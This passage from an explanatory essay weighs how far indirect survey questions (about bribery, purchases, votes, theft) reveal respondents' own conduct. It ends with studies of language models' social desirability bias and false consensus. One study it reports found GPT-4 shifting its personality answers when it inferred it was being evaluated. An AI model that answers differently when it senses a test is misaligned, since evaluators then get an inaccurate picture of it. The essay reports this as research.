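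(90 × 15.4 − 25 × 3.7)/65 ≈ 19.9%

Azfar and Murrell applied this rate to all firms, which raised their estimate of the share paying bribes from 14.9% to 19.9%.

This last step assumes that reticent managers pay bribes as often as candid ones. If they are instead innocent people who are nervous about questions, their denials were true and the original figure needed little correction. Azfar and Murrell reply that households reported more corruption in the business registry in regions with more reticent managers, with a correlation of 0.41. This counts against the idea that reticent managers simply live in less corrupt places, but it doesn't show that they themselves pay more bribes. Older managers were more often reticent, which Azfar and Murrell attribute to years under a repressive regime, but a fear of strangers' questions learned that way would affect innocent managers too.

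The coin results count against the deniability reply, because many managers would not say "yes" even though it might have meant only that the coin came up heads. Azfar and Murrell also cite a review of earlier studies in which direct questions missed 45% of sensitive acts on average and randomised response still missed 38%. Randomised response is therefore a doubtful standard for checking the accuracy of indirect questions, including in the Kassel experiment with the running shoe.

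### "Businesses like yours" in Romania

Azfar and Murrell also asked some managers about bribes paid by their own business and others about "businesses like yours". The admission rates were virtually the same, and the reticent managers admitted less than the non-reticent ones by a similar margin under both wordings.

Stephenson's dilemma predicts equal rates if managers see through the question, and these managers almost certainly understood its purpose. The question was about specific dealings, such as obtaining a registration code, chosen because the manager's firm had probably been through them. However, the comparison of reticent managers is very weak because only two of the 54 admitted to any payment. The overall comparison is better, but if half the sample received each wording, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about six points.

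Another part of the survey asked how common various corrupt practices were among officials, without mentioning the respondent's business. For the most common practices, such as favouring acquaintances, reticent managers answered much like the rest. But only 25% of them said that anyone at the business registry took bribes in return for lower fees, compared with 48% of the others. Some people seem reluctant to show that they know about bribery at all, even when the question is about somebody else, so for them b is well below zero.

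### Is the Peruvian figure 19% or 58%?

Kraay and Murrell's *Misunderestimating Corruption* applies a more elaborate version of the method to an Enterprise Survey in Peru. Of 527 managers, 19% said that firms like theirs make informal payments to officials. After adjusting for reticence, the paper estimates the true share at 58%.

Their model has four unknowns. A share r of managers are reticent, and a reticent manager hides the truth on any given question with probability q. The share who are guilty is g among the reticent and kg among the candid, with k between 0 and 1. The raw share of "yes" answers to the bribery question is then

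rg(1 − q) + (1 − r)kg

and the true share is higher by rgq. Kraay and Murrell estimated the unknowns from the average answers to the bribery question and the coin questions, the correlation between them, and the spread of the coin answers. For Peru they obtained r = 0.56, q = 0.76, g = 0.90 and k = 0.19, which adds 38 points to the raw figure.

Kraay and Murrell acknowledge that the Peruvian question does not ask whether the manager's own firm pays. They label a "yes" as guilt because readers usually interpret it that way. But their model assumes that a reticent manager may say "no" when he is guilty, and that no innocent manager says "yes". This is reasonable for a direct question, because few people falsely confess to bribery. With the indirect question, a manager who pays nothing but believes that his competitors do will honestly say "yes". The model cannot correct for his answer, so it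 can only adjust the bribery figure upward.

The correlation between answers to the bribery question and the coin questions was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. In the model, about 21% of reticent managers and 17% of candid ones say "yes" to the bribery question. These rates are similar in the model because reticent firms are more than five times as likely to pay bribes but usually hide it. A simpler possibility is that managers took the question literally and saw no danger in it, so reticence did not affect their answers. The correlation would then be near zero, and 19% would be a fair summary of what managers believe about firms like theirs.

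The model also assumes that the guilt rate is the same for bribery as for tax evasion, unfair dismissal and the other acts in the coin questions. Even if its assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise, since the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 91%. A second statistical method gave 54%, but only by setting g to 100%, which would mean that every reticent manager had done all of the acts. The results show that many Peruvian managers distrusted the coin questions, but how much bribery they concealed when asked about "firms like yours" depends on how they understood those words.

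### Builders in Kabul

To find out how managers understand the question, a researcher can compare firms that probably differ in how much they pay in bribes. Stephenson describes how Clarke did this with a 2009 survey of construction managers in Kabul. Some firms had bid for Afghan government contracts, while others had bid only for contracts with international organisations. Bribery was presumably more common in government contracts. Yet managers at the firms that bid only for international contracts were significantly more likely to say that "establishments like yours" pay bribes.

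If managers had been describing their own firms honestly, the difference should have gone the other way. Suppose 60% of the government bidders paid bribes, 20% of the others did, and w was 0.3. This difference in conduct would have made the government bidders' answers 12 points higher. To reverse that gap, the other firms' estimates of bribery in the industry would have to be more than 17 points higher than the government bidders', or the government bidders would have to hide more of their own bribery. Stephenson considers both explanations and finds it more natural that the firms that avoided government work assumed their competitors paid.

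Another explanation reverses cause and effect. *The Effect of Corruption on Competition for Government Contracts* (2010), which also uses Afghan data, suggests that corruption may discourage firms from bidding for government work. A builder who gave up on government contracts because officials demanded bribes could report widespread bribery from experience. A reader's comment on the Global Anticorruption Blog post suggests that a firm with strict rules may exaggerate bribery out of frustration, or blame a lost contract on a competitor's bribe. If any of these explanations is right, a high answer is poor evidence that the firm giving it pays bribes.

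### Reticent managers and indirect questions

In *Does respondent reticence affect the results of corruption surveys?*, Clausen, Kraay and Murrell examined an Enterprise Survey conducted in Nigeria in 2008 and 2009 and classed 13.1% of respondents as highly likely to be reticent. According to Stephenson, these managers were less likely than others to acknowledge bribes when asked directly, but their answers did not differ significantly when the question was indirect and asked about "firms in your line of business".

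This could mean that the indirect wording made reticent managers candid. As Stephenson points out, it could equally mean that everyone took the question literally, so reticent managers had nothing to hide. In the formula, the result suggests that b was about the same for both groups. It provides no information about w, which determines whether the answers reflect anything about the managers' own firms.

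The evidence from Bangladesh and Sri Lanka is harder to interpret because two accounts of it conflict. *Do Indirect Questions Reduce Lying about Corruption?* (Clarke, Friesenbichler and Wong, 2015) reports in its abstract that reticence greatly affects estimates of corruption from both direct and indirect questions. Stephenson describes what appears to be the same study, based on enterprise surveys in the two countries, but says that reticent managers did not seem to answer the indirect questions differently.

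Neither the abstract nor Stephenson's post gives the figures needed to resolve their disagreement. The abstract deserves more weight because it is the researchers' own summary, but Clarke later cited the paper for the more cautious claim that evidence on indirect questions is mixed. The disagreement matters because the abstract implies that indirect wording leaves much of the bias in place, whereas Stephenson's version leaves open whether it removes the bias or changes what the question measures.

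Slides by Fola Malomo show a third pattern. Of the firms that never said "yes" to the coin questions, 61% reported bribery when asked indirectly, compared with 44% to 59% of the other groups. Reticent firms may pay more bribes and have felt able to say so when the question was indirect, or they may just think worse of their competitors.

### Is a higher figure a better one?

Malomo's slides conclude that indirect questions are preferable to randomised response because they give a higher estimate of bribery. Survey researchers call this criterion "more is better". Lesne explains in *Against the “More-Is-Better” Principle in Corruption Survey Design* that it favours the wording that produces the most reports of the sensitive behaviour and the fewest refusals to answer. He objects that a new wording can also change how respondents understand the question, or how well they can answer it, and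 so raise the figure without making anyone more honest.

Preferring the higher figure makes sense if both versions of a survey measure the same thing and respondents err only by hiding bribes. A researcher who replaces a face-to-face interview with a private questionnaire but keeps the same questions has some reason to prefer the higher figure. Replacing "your firm" with "firms like yours" meets neither condition, because respondents may now describe other firms and may overstate how many of them pay bribes.

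The possible error is large because perceptions of corruption can differ enormously from experience of it. U4, a research centre on corruption, cites a Eurobarometer survey in which 89% of Spanish respondents said that corruption was widespread in their country, while about 1% reported any direct experience of it. U4 adds that both figures may be wrong. But if even a tenth of respondents gave their general impression when asked about experience, the reported rate would rise from 1% to nearly 10%, and by the "more is better" standard this would count as an improvement.

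Refusal rates are no more reliable as a guide to candour. In Romania, 22% of reticent managers somehow avoided the questions about informal payments, compared with 4% of the rest, so fewer refusals might have meant more candour. In Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, Clarke and colleagues found that reticent managers were less likely to refuse than others, possibly because they thought a refusal would look like an admission. A low refusal rate in those two countries could partly reflect managers who lied instead of refusing.

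Many surveys ask about bribes only if a manager first says that an official visited the firm, so a manager can also avoid the bribery question by denying the visit. Karalashvili, Kraay and Murrell, in *Doing the Survey Two-Step*, modelled both stages for dealings with tax officials in seven countries. They estimated that managers answered 40% of corruption questions reticently on average, and that standard measures understated bribery by between 12% (in Nigeria) and 90% (in Turkey). In some countries, most of the error came from managers who denied the visit. Rewording the bribery question cannot reduce that error, because those managers are never asked it.

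## Tests against purchases, votes and recorded conduct

Researchers can check survey answers about purchases and votes against records. Bribes have no reliable register, so researchers who study them can only compare one kind of answer with another. Suppose people estimate that 60% of shoppers would buy an ethically dubious product, but only 20% say they would buy it themselves. If 55% of similar people then buy it when a shop offers it, the indirect figure was nearly right and the direct one was far too low, whatever respondents were thinking when they answered.

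A match can still be due to luck, for example if people think too badly of others and their remaining politeness happens to cancel the error. That gives the researcher no reason to expect a match on the next subject.

To test accuracy for individuals, a researcher has to match each person's answer with that person's own purchase or vote. She should also check whether the indirect answer adds anything to the direct one, because asking about other people is of little use if the respondent's own account predicts just as well. The record of the purchase or vote has to come from somebody other than the respondent, since a person who lies in one survey can repeat the lie in a later one.

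### What other shoppers would pay

Governments sometimes need to know what people would pay for things that no shop sells, such as the survival of a rare species. When economists ask, people often give a higher figure than they would really pay. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *An Inferred Valuation Method*, argue that part of the error arises because people enjoy saying that they would pay. A shopper who says she would pay extra for organic apples can feel generous without spending anything. Predicting what somebody else would pay should give her less of that pleasure, so Lusk and Norwood asked participants to predict what other people would pay instead of what they would pay themselves.

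They report that a laboratory experiment supported this method, which they call inferred valuation. According to Stachtiaris, Drichoutis and Klonaris (2011), in *Preference reversals in Contingent and Inferred valuation methods*, the inferred values were lower than the values people stated hypothetically for themselves, and close to those in an experiment with real payments.

A companion paper, *Bridging the gap between laboratory experiments and naturally occurring markets* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009), found that people in the laboratory overstated their preferences for familiar goods with a moral side, compared with their behavior in ordinary markets. Inferred valuation could narrow the gap for goods with a moral side, and in some cases the conventional value was more than twice the inferred one. However, people understated their preferences for an unfamiliar good with little moral appeal.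 An indirect question that lowered every value would have made that error worse, so a lower figure is not more trustworthy just because it is lower. The same is true of a higher figure in a bribery survey.

Real payments in a laboratory are not a perfect standard either, because participants still spend the money in front of an experimenter. Norwood and Lusk (2011) included real payments in their study of social desirability bias, *Social Desirability Bias in Real, Hypothetical, and Inferred Valuation Experiments*, to make this kind of comparison.

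An experiment from the University of Gothenburg gave a less favourable result. In *Do you do what you say*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2008) had students choose between donations and money for themselves. In one version, the choices were hypothetical and students answered for themselves, after a short script warning them against overstating. In another, they said how an average student would choose. In a third, the payoffs were real. Compared with the real choices, students' answers were more generous when they answered for themselves and less generous when they answered for the average student. Both errors appeared mainly among women, and Carlsson and colleagues think a wish to preserve one's self-image probably explains them.

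A researcher who treated the gap between the two hypothetical answers as desirability bias would therefore have overestimated the bias. In Epley and Dunning's charity study, by contrast, predictions about others were still too generous, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

Stachtiaris and colleagues tried the method on shoppers at supermarket entrances. They collected 588 questionnaires about olive oil and apples, then another 192 about olive oil and eggs. Half the shoppers said what they would pay for quality products, such as organic ones, and half predicted what the average consumer would pay. Among shoppers who often bought such products and felt they should, the indirect question produced lower amounts than the direct one, as Lusk and Norwood would expect. Among those who seldom bought them, it produced higher amounts.

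As in the survey about a graduate student association, this reversal could occur even if everyone answers honestly. A man who never buys organic oil may know that other people do, and so name a higher price for the average consumer than for himself. Stachtiaris and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people who think they care less about prices than the average shopper will predict lower values for others. The researchers had no purchase records to compare with the answers, so they couldn't tell whether the higher or lower figures were closer to the truth.

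They also checked whether the prices made sense. Some shoppers priced a quality product alone, and others priced the same product bundled with a smaller amount of an ordinary one. The bundle is worth more, but people who see only one of the two sometimes price the bundle lower. This inconsistency was weak overall, but inferred valuation was more prone to it, perhaps because people think less carefully about what somebody else would pay.

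Entem, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2022) later used inferred valuation in a survey on improving the status of species at risk, reported in *Using inferred valuation to quantify survey and social desirability bias*. They point out that surveys are the only way to estimate what people would pay for something they never use. No purchase can therefore confirm the answers. The economics paper *What would others do?* examines how inferred values relate to people's sense that their income is similar to that of their neighbours or the average citizen. A rich respondent may honestly predict that the average citizen would pay less than she would because he has less to spend.

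All of these results concern averages. Lusk and Norwood's experiments support the claim that inferred valuation is accurate at the group level for goods with a moral side, while the Gothenburg experiment counts against it. Neither result shows that a participant who predicts that others will pay a high price would pay one herself.

### Asking voters about their friends

Elections provide a better benchmark, because officials count the votes. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) added an indirect question to polls before the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. They asked respondents to think of the adults they had been in touch with during the past month, including friends, family and colleagues, and to say what percentage of the likely voters among them would choose each candidate. They compared these answers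 with what respondents said about their own voting intentions.

Members of the same team later repeated the comparison in the Netherlands, Sweden and Austria. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) reports the Dutch and Swedish results. *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), a news article from CSH, the research institute where Galesic works, adds the Austrian ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points across candidates or parties, with the smaller ones combined as "other".

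| Election and poll | Respondents | Own intention | Social circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, GfK | 1,822 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| US 2016, University of Southern California (USC) | 2,229 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1,003 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 1,003 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Austria 2024 | 990 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

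The social-circle question had the smaller error in every poll, although the Dutch difference was not statistically significant on this measure. An average of many ordinary polls can still be more accurate. Before the first round in France, the average of 20 polls was off by 0.8 points.

In both US polls, however, the social-circle question predicted the margin between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump less accurately than the direct question about respondents' own intentions did. In the GfK poll, nearly all the improvement came from minor candidates, whose share the direct question overstated by 4.9 points, compared with 0.4 for the social-circle question. The error for Clinton stayed at 2.0 points, and the error for Trump fell only from 2.9 to 2.4.

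The question about respondents' friends did better at predicting which candidate would win each state. In the USC poll, answers to it correctly predicted 77% of state winners, compared with 61% for the direct question. It was also the only question in either poll whose answers predicted an electoral college majority for Trump. There were only 44 respondents per state on average, so information about their friends was especially useful.

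#### What the friends add

The improvement can't come from projection alone. If all respondents attributed their own votes to their friends, the two questions would give the same average, apart from any votes that people hid when asked directly. A stereotype of the typical voter doesn't explain it either, because the question is about specific people the respondents know.

A poll of 1,000 people who each know how ten friends will vote contains information about many more than 1,000 voters. In the GfK poll, the standard error for Clinton's share, a measure of chance variation, was 1.22 points for the direct question and 0.78 for the social-circle question. A poll using only the direct question would need about 2.4 times as many respondents to reach 0.78. Part of the reduction is automatic, because a respondent who chooses one candidate counts as 0% or 100%, while estimates for a whole circle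 are usually less extreme.

There is some direct evidence that people can describe their friends accurately. In *Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts*, Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked 5,351 Americans about the ages and education of their social contacts. The answers matched census figures more closely than the respondents' own ages and education did, and they captured young and less educated people better even after the usual weighting. Respondents whose contacts resembled their state's population in age and education also gave estimates of their friends' votes that were closer to the state's result.

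Olsson and colleagues then combined respondents' answers about their own voting intentions, their friends' votes and the vote shares they expected in their state for the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They used regression to estimate how much a respondent's prediction for the state depends on her own vote and how much on her friends' votes. The method treats her own vote as one observation and her friends' votes as several, and it gives less weight to information everybody shares, such as published polls, so that the forecast does not count it thousands of times.

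In 2018 the resulting forecast weighted answers about friends at about 65%, expectations for the state at 24% and respondents' own intentions at 11%. The weights for 2020 were 59%, 27% and 13%. An answer about friends therefore counted about as much as the intentions of five or six other voters. This suggests that much of the apparent false consensus in predictions about a whole state comes from people's surroundings rather than from generalizing their own intentions. But the calculation assumes that people report their friends' votes accurately. If they partly project their own votes onto their friends, some of the weight on friends belongs to their own intentions.

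For a pollster, such projection is an error. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *On the robustness of social-circle surveys*, ran simulations in which people overestimated how similar their friends were to them, mostly had like-minded friends, or declined to take the poll. The simulations suggested that the social-circle question should keep its advantage under all these conditions. In an experiment, a simple prompt in the survey significantly reduced the tendency to assume similarity, although Ahlstrom-Vij calls this evidence preliminary.

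#### Are the friends a cover story?

Galesic and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to say their friends support an unpopular candidate than to admit supporting one themselves. The evidence for this is mixed. In Sweden, the populist Sweden Democrats won 17.5% of the vote. The direct question gave them 19.0% and the social-circle question 18.1%, so respondents were not concealing support for the party on a large scale. In the Netherlands, the direct question understated support for the populist Party for Freedom by less than a point. The social-circle question was slightly more accurate for both parties, but neither difference was significant.

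Turnout is a better test, since most people think they ought to vote. The USC Schaeffer Center suggests that people may be reluctant to admit that they won't vote but have no need to exaggerate about their friends. In the first round in France, turnout was 75.8%. Respondents' answers about themselves implied 89.6%, while their estimates for their friends implied 74.7%. In the United States, however, both questions in both polls overestimated turnout by at least 18 points. Poll respondents may also be more likely to vote than their friends, in which case their direct answers could be honest.

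Asking people about their friends can also make a prediction less accurate. The Dutch Labour Party won 5.7% of the vote, but the social-circle question predicted 14.0% and the direct question 10.2%. Labour had been much larger at the previous election, so respondents may have been remembering how their friends used to vote.

According to CSH, the researchers have now found the same advantage in eight elections. In the 2024 US and Austrian elections, asking about all voters worked slightly better still, which it had not done in earlier US elections. Asking about a broad group can therefore give accurate group-level results when people are well informed, but this probably depends partly on the quality of the news and polls they have seen.

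### Predicting a respondent's own vote

The USC poll followed 1,263 people from August until after the 2016 election, which allowed Galesic and colleagues to test individual accuracy as well. For those who voted, they estimated how well a person's own intention and her friends' expected votes, both reported just before the election, predicted the vote she reported afterwards. With all quantities on a scale from 0 to 100, their equation for Trump was approximately

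predicted vote = −0.7 + 0.89 × own intention + 0.15 × friends' share

If someone reports a 50% chance of voting for Trump, the equation predicts a 56% chance when 80% of their friends support him and a 47% chance when only 20% do. Friends' support adds some information, but the respondent's own intention matters about six times as much. Among people who intended to vote for Trump, 94% later said they had done so, as did 91% of those who intended to vote for Clinton, so a direct question left little room for an indirect one to improve the prediction.

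Expectations about who would win the election added nothing to the prediction. Of the measures in this analysis, they are the closest to a question about people in general, although a candidate's chance of winning differs from the percentage of people who support him.

A researcher who had no direct answers could still learn a good deal from answers about friends. The share of friends whom respondents expected to vote for Trump correlated at 0.75 with respondents' own intentions. People choose friends like themselves, influence one another and may also project their own intentions onto friends, and the correlation does not separate these causes. Galesic and colleagues found that people whose intentions conflicted with their friends' were less likely to vote as they had intended. In such cases, the indirect answer seems to have predicted a change of mind rather than exposed a concealed preference.

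These votes were self-reported, because the ballot is secret and no official record shows which candidate a respondent chose. A person who hid her support for Trump before the election could also hide it afterwards, which would make the direct question look more accurate than it was. Elections therefore give strong evidence about how accurate a question is for groups, but much weaker evidence about its accuracy for individuals.

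### Estimates of theft in hiring tests

A pollster may want to know how many people steal, but an employer wants to know whether a particular applicant is likely to. Some employers use overt integrity tests, which are questionnaires that ask openly about theft. These tests may ask what proportion of employees steal from their employers, and a high estimate counts as a warning sign about the applicant.

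Asking job applicants how common theft is assumes that thieves think it is more common than honest people do. The false consensus effect makes that plausible, and thieves may also know other thieves. But a cashier whose last three colleagues stole may honestly give a high estimate, and she will lose marks for it. An applicant who realizes what the question is for can give a low estimate.

Even if thieves and honest people give different estimates on average, the estimates may identify few thieves. Suppose that 10% of applicants would steal and that their estimates average 40%, compared with 30% for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. An employer who rejects everyone with an estimate above 50% will reject about 31% of the thieves and 16% of the honest applicants. Because most applicants are honest, about 82% of the people she rejects would not have stolen.

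Whether such a test appears to work depends heavily on how researchers measure theft. Many studies compare scores with people's own admissions, but willingness to speak frankly can affect both. For example, suppose half of applicants are candid and half are guarded, and 30% of each group have stolen. The candid applicants estimate that 40% of employees steal and admit their own thefts, while the guarded ones estimate 20% and deny everything. People who admit theft will then give an average estimate of 40%, compared with 28% for those who don't, even though people who have stolen and people who haven't give the same average estimate.

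Records have the opposite weakness, because employers catch few thieves. Suppose again that 30% of employees steal, and that employers catch one thief in ten at random. A true correlation of 0.42 between test scores and theft would then shrink to about 0.11 in the records.

*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, found that the correlation between test scores and harmful conduct at work in general had a strength of 0.42 when employees reported on themselves and 0.15 when the evidence came from employee records. Much of this difference could arise because records miss offences, or because candid employees admit more on both the test and the self-report. The correlations suggest that the tests have some accuracy for individuals. But they are for whole tests, which may include direct questions about the applicant's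 own attitudes and past conduct, so they don't show that asking applicants to estimate other people's theft contributes to that accuracy.

### When answers about others predict one's own conduct

A change that makes a poll's estimate for the whole group more accurate can make its answers worse at predicting how individuals vote. Suppose that 40% of a population support a candidate, but his supporters avoid polls and make up only 30% of the sample. Respondents are asked what percentage of their friends support him. The true figure is 55% for supporters' friends and 30% for everyone else's. If respondents count correctly, the average answer is 37.5%, and supporters' answers are 25 points higher than other people's. If they also give their own vote a weight of 0.2, the average falls to 36%, but the gap between the two groups grows to 40 points. A prompt that stopped people from assuming their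 friends vote as they do would therefore bring the average 1.5 points closer to the true 40%, but make it harder to tell from the answers who supports the candidate.

The best evidence that an indirect answer predicts the respondent's own conduct comes from voters' reports about their friends. The voters knew the people they were asked about, resembled them and could be influenced by them. Many friends also discuss politics openly, unlike theft or bribery. Even so, the reports improved predictions only a little beyond the voters' own stated intentions, and they were most useful for people who might still change their minds. When people hide a behavior even from friends, an indirect answer can predict a person's conduct only if the behavior, or the people he meets through it, has changed his idea of what others do, and if he is willing to report that idea.

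## What a language model draws on when asked about people

Language models' questionnaire answers show social desirability bias, so survey researchers' remedies for it are relevant to models too. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models from several companies a 100-item questionnaire about the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), varying how many items a model saw at once. When GPT-4 answered 20 items in one prompt instead of one at a time, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, while its scores on the other four traits, which are desirable, rose. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. The other models' answers shifted in the same direction, mostly by less.

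Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models inferring that they are being evaluated. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one changed its answers about as much as showing it five items. However, recognition and bias are only loosely linked. GPT-3.5 identified the survey less often than Google's PaLM 2 (45% against 55%), but its scores shifted more. The experiment measures only a change in desirability bias, not its full size, because nobody knows what GPT-4's unbiased neuroticism score would be.

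Later studies suggest that desirability bias depends heavily on the task. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in invented management decisions, and desirability bias ranked only 23rd in average strength. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personality questionnaires and artificial personas with known trait profiles, so they could compare each answer with a correct one. Ordinary rating scales produced consistently large desirability bias. The bias fell substantially when the models had to choose between two statements of similar desirability, and the answers still largely matched the assigned profiles. Unlike an indirect question, this method doesn't involve beliefs about other people.

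Other remedies have worked less well on models than on people. In a factorial survey, respondents judge short descriptions of people whose attributes vary at random, which can hide the purpose of the study. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to eleven models and about 500 people per survey. In one, respondents imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Other things being equal, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men on a five-point scale. The basic version of the largest Llama model rated them 0.18 points lower, but the version trained further to follow instructions rated them 0.05 points higher.

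Weeber and colleagues don't believe the models really favour such applicants, because two other tests of the same models still found the usual stereotypes. They suggest words such as "trans" trigger approved answers that the models learned in training. If so, a description that hides a survey's purpose from a person may fail with a model, because it still contains the sensitive word. This hypothesis doesn't fit every model, since the basic version of Mistral, without the extra training, already rated trans women 0.17 points higher than men.

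### A well-informed outsider

Unlike a human respondent, a language model isn't one of the "most people" an indirect question is about, so its own answer isn't even a sample of one from that group. Its training text also contains far more reports of what people think and do than anyone could collect in a lifetime.

Both differences suggest that a model's own position should hardly affect its estimates of people. Under the rational account of false consensus, someone whose other knowledge is worth n observations should give their own position a weight of 1/(n + 1). If the training text is worth even 1,000 observations on some subject, the model's own position should move its estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Arguably, it should not move the estimate at all, because the derivation assumes that the respondent belongs to the group.

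This is an inference from the theory of human judgment, not an experimental result. Models may not combine evidence rationally, and even a large amount of text may contain little good evidence about conduct that people hide. But if the inference is right, the weight w in the formula is close to zero for a model, and its answer about "most people" is a forecast about people that reveals nothing about the model.

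A model's answers about itself and about others may be very similar. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus answered that it disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly answered that most people would agree.

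Projection would produce such a close match, but so would drawing both answers from the same source. If a model has learned from human writing that accountants are good at mathematics, it can use that writing both to agree with the statement and to predict that others will agree.

Many of the matches may also mean little. If a model says "yes" to 80% of statements under each question, and the two sets of answers are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree 68% of the time. The yes-or-no format may add to this. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting a question into that format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. A general lean toward "yes" or "no" would make the answers to the two questions more alike.

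### False consensus with a supplied answer

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) reports the best-known test of false consensus in models. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the four stories that Ross and colleagues had used with students in 1977. Each model played the role of 40 undergraduates, who differed in name, gender and whether they were Korean or American.

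The human procedure for measuring false consensus requires some respondents who choose each option, but in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 characters made the same choice. Choi and colleagues therefore inserted each option into the conversation as if the model had already chosen it, then asked what percentage of the character's peers would choose each option.

The table gives the false consensus gaps in percentage points. Each gap is the average estimate for one option when the researchers had supplied that option, minus the average estimate for the same option when they had supplied the other one.

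| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Appear in a supermarket commercial | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay or contest a traffic fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote on the space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The 16 gaps average 10.6 points, compared with 19.3 for the human results that Choi and colleagues list for the same stories. Twelve of the 16 are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it would be with forty independent people, because one model plays all forty characters and they differ only in name, gender and culture. Even LLaMA 2's one-point gap counts as significant.

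The gap also depended on the rest of the prompt, so no single value of w could describe these models' answers. Adding an argument for the option opposite to the supplied one reversed the gap in the supermarket story in all four models. Claude 3's went from 25.5 points to −29.5. Adding irrelevant reasoning raised LLaMA 2's gap in the same story from 1.0 to 37.0. Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering cut its gap in the space story from 20.0 to 0.3, but asking it to reason and then reconsider raised its gap in the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5.

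Choi and colleagues conclude that popular models have the false consensus effect. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a choice in the conversation can change the estimate that follows it. Because they assigned the choice themselves, the gap in estimates can't come from like-minded friends or other differences in background, which makes this evidence cleaner than the human evidence in that respect.

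But because they assigned the choice, it was not the model's own. In most cases, one of the two supplied options was one that the model had never picked when free to choose. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model's existing attitudes influence what it says about people. (Choi and colleagues report that free choices also produced the effect where a model had picked both options. Those choices, too, would normally remain in the conversation when the model made its estimate.)

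The supplied answer could have been an anchor. Malberg and colleagues asked models whether they would allocate more than a given percentage of a budget, such as 87%, and then how much they would allocate. In 19 of 20 models, the second answer shifted toward the number in the first question. Opinions can have a similar effect. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied conversations between models and measured the influence of the opening speaker's stance separately from each model's default stance and its tendency to agree. Neither study repeats Choi's test, but both make it plausible that text already in the prompt caused the gaps.

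The gap may also come from the role the models played. The prompt told each model that it was an undergraduate, and real undergraduates show false consensus. A model that imitates them well should give the same estimate as a student who had made that choice. The gap would then reflect what the model has learned about students, including their biases, even if the model's own position had no influence.

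A better test would be to ask for the model's position in one conversation and its estimate of other people's positions in another. Researchers could also compare answers to different but related questions, as *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) did with human participants. Participants made choices about taking risks and sharing money, then predicted what an AI system would choose. Their predictions correlated with their own choices, but they might have remembered those choices and repeated them. The researchers therefore also compared predictions in one risk problem with choices in another. Choices in the other risk problem explained the predictions much better than choices about sharing money did, which suggests that participants were drawing on their general attitude to risk.

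The same check on a model would rule out anchoring, as long as its earlier answer was not in the prompt. It would not rule out a common source, since the same training text may have shaped both answers. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the model's position and see whether its estimates of people change with it. Brockers and colleagues found that training a model on strongly opinionated statements changed the opinion its conversations settled on. But such statements are also examples of what people say, so the training could change the model's beliefs about people directly.

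### "This respondent" instead of "you"

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, cite Robert Fisher's 1993 study as a reason to try third-person wording on models. Silicon sampling uses a model to simulate survey respondents. Chapala and colleagues created 5,441 profiles with characteristics drawn from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters' opinions. Each profile listed a person's age, race, gender, party, ideology, church attendance and interest in politics. Three models then answered ten of the survey's questions for each profile.

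For nine of the questions, the researchers could identify a socially desirable answer, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. They measured how much more the simulated answers favored it than the human answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a simple choice between options, a gap of 0.2 means the model chose the desirable option 20 percentage points more often than people did. On average, all three models favored the desirable answers more than people did.

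Next, they reworded the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. They also edited four of the ten questions in other ways, such as replacing judgmental words or relabelling the options. Because these edits could have caused any improvement, they also tested the third-person wording alone. The table shows how much each version changed the absolute gap, which counts a lean in either direction as an error. The brackets contain 95% intervals across the nine questions.

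| Model | Average gap before | Average absolute gap before | Change with full rewording | Change with third person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.224 | 0.314 | −0.065 (−0.124 to −0.006) | −0.064 (−0.122 to −0.006) |
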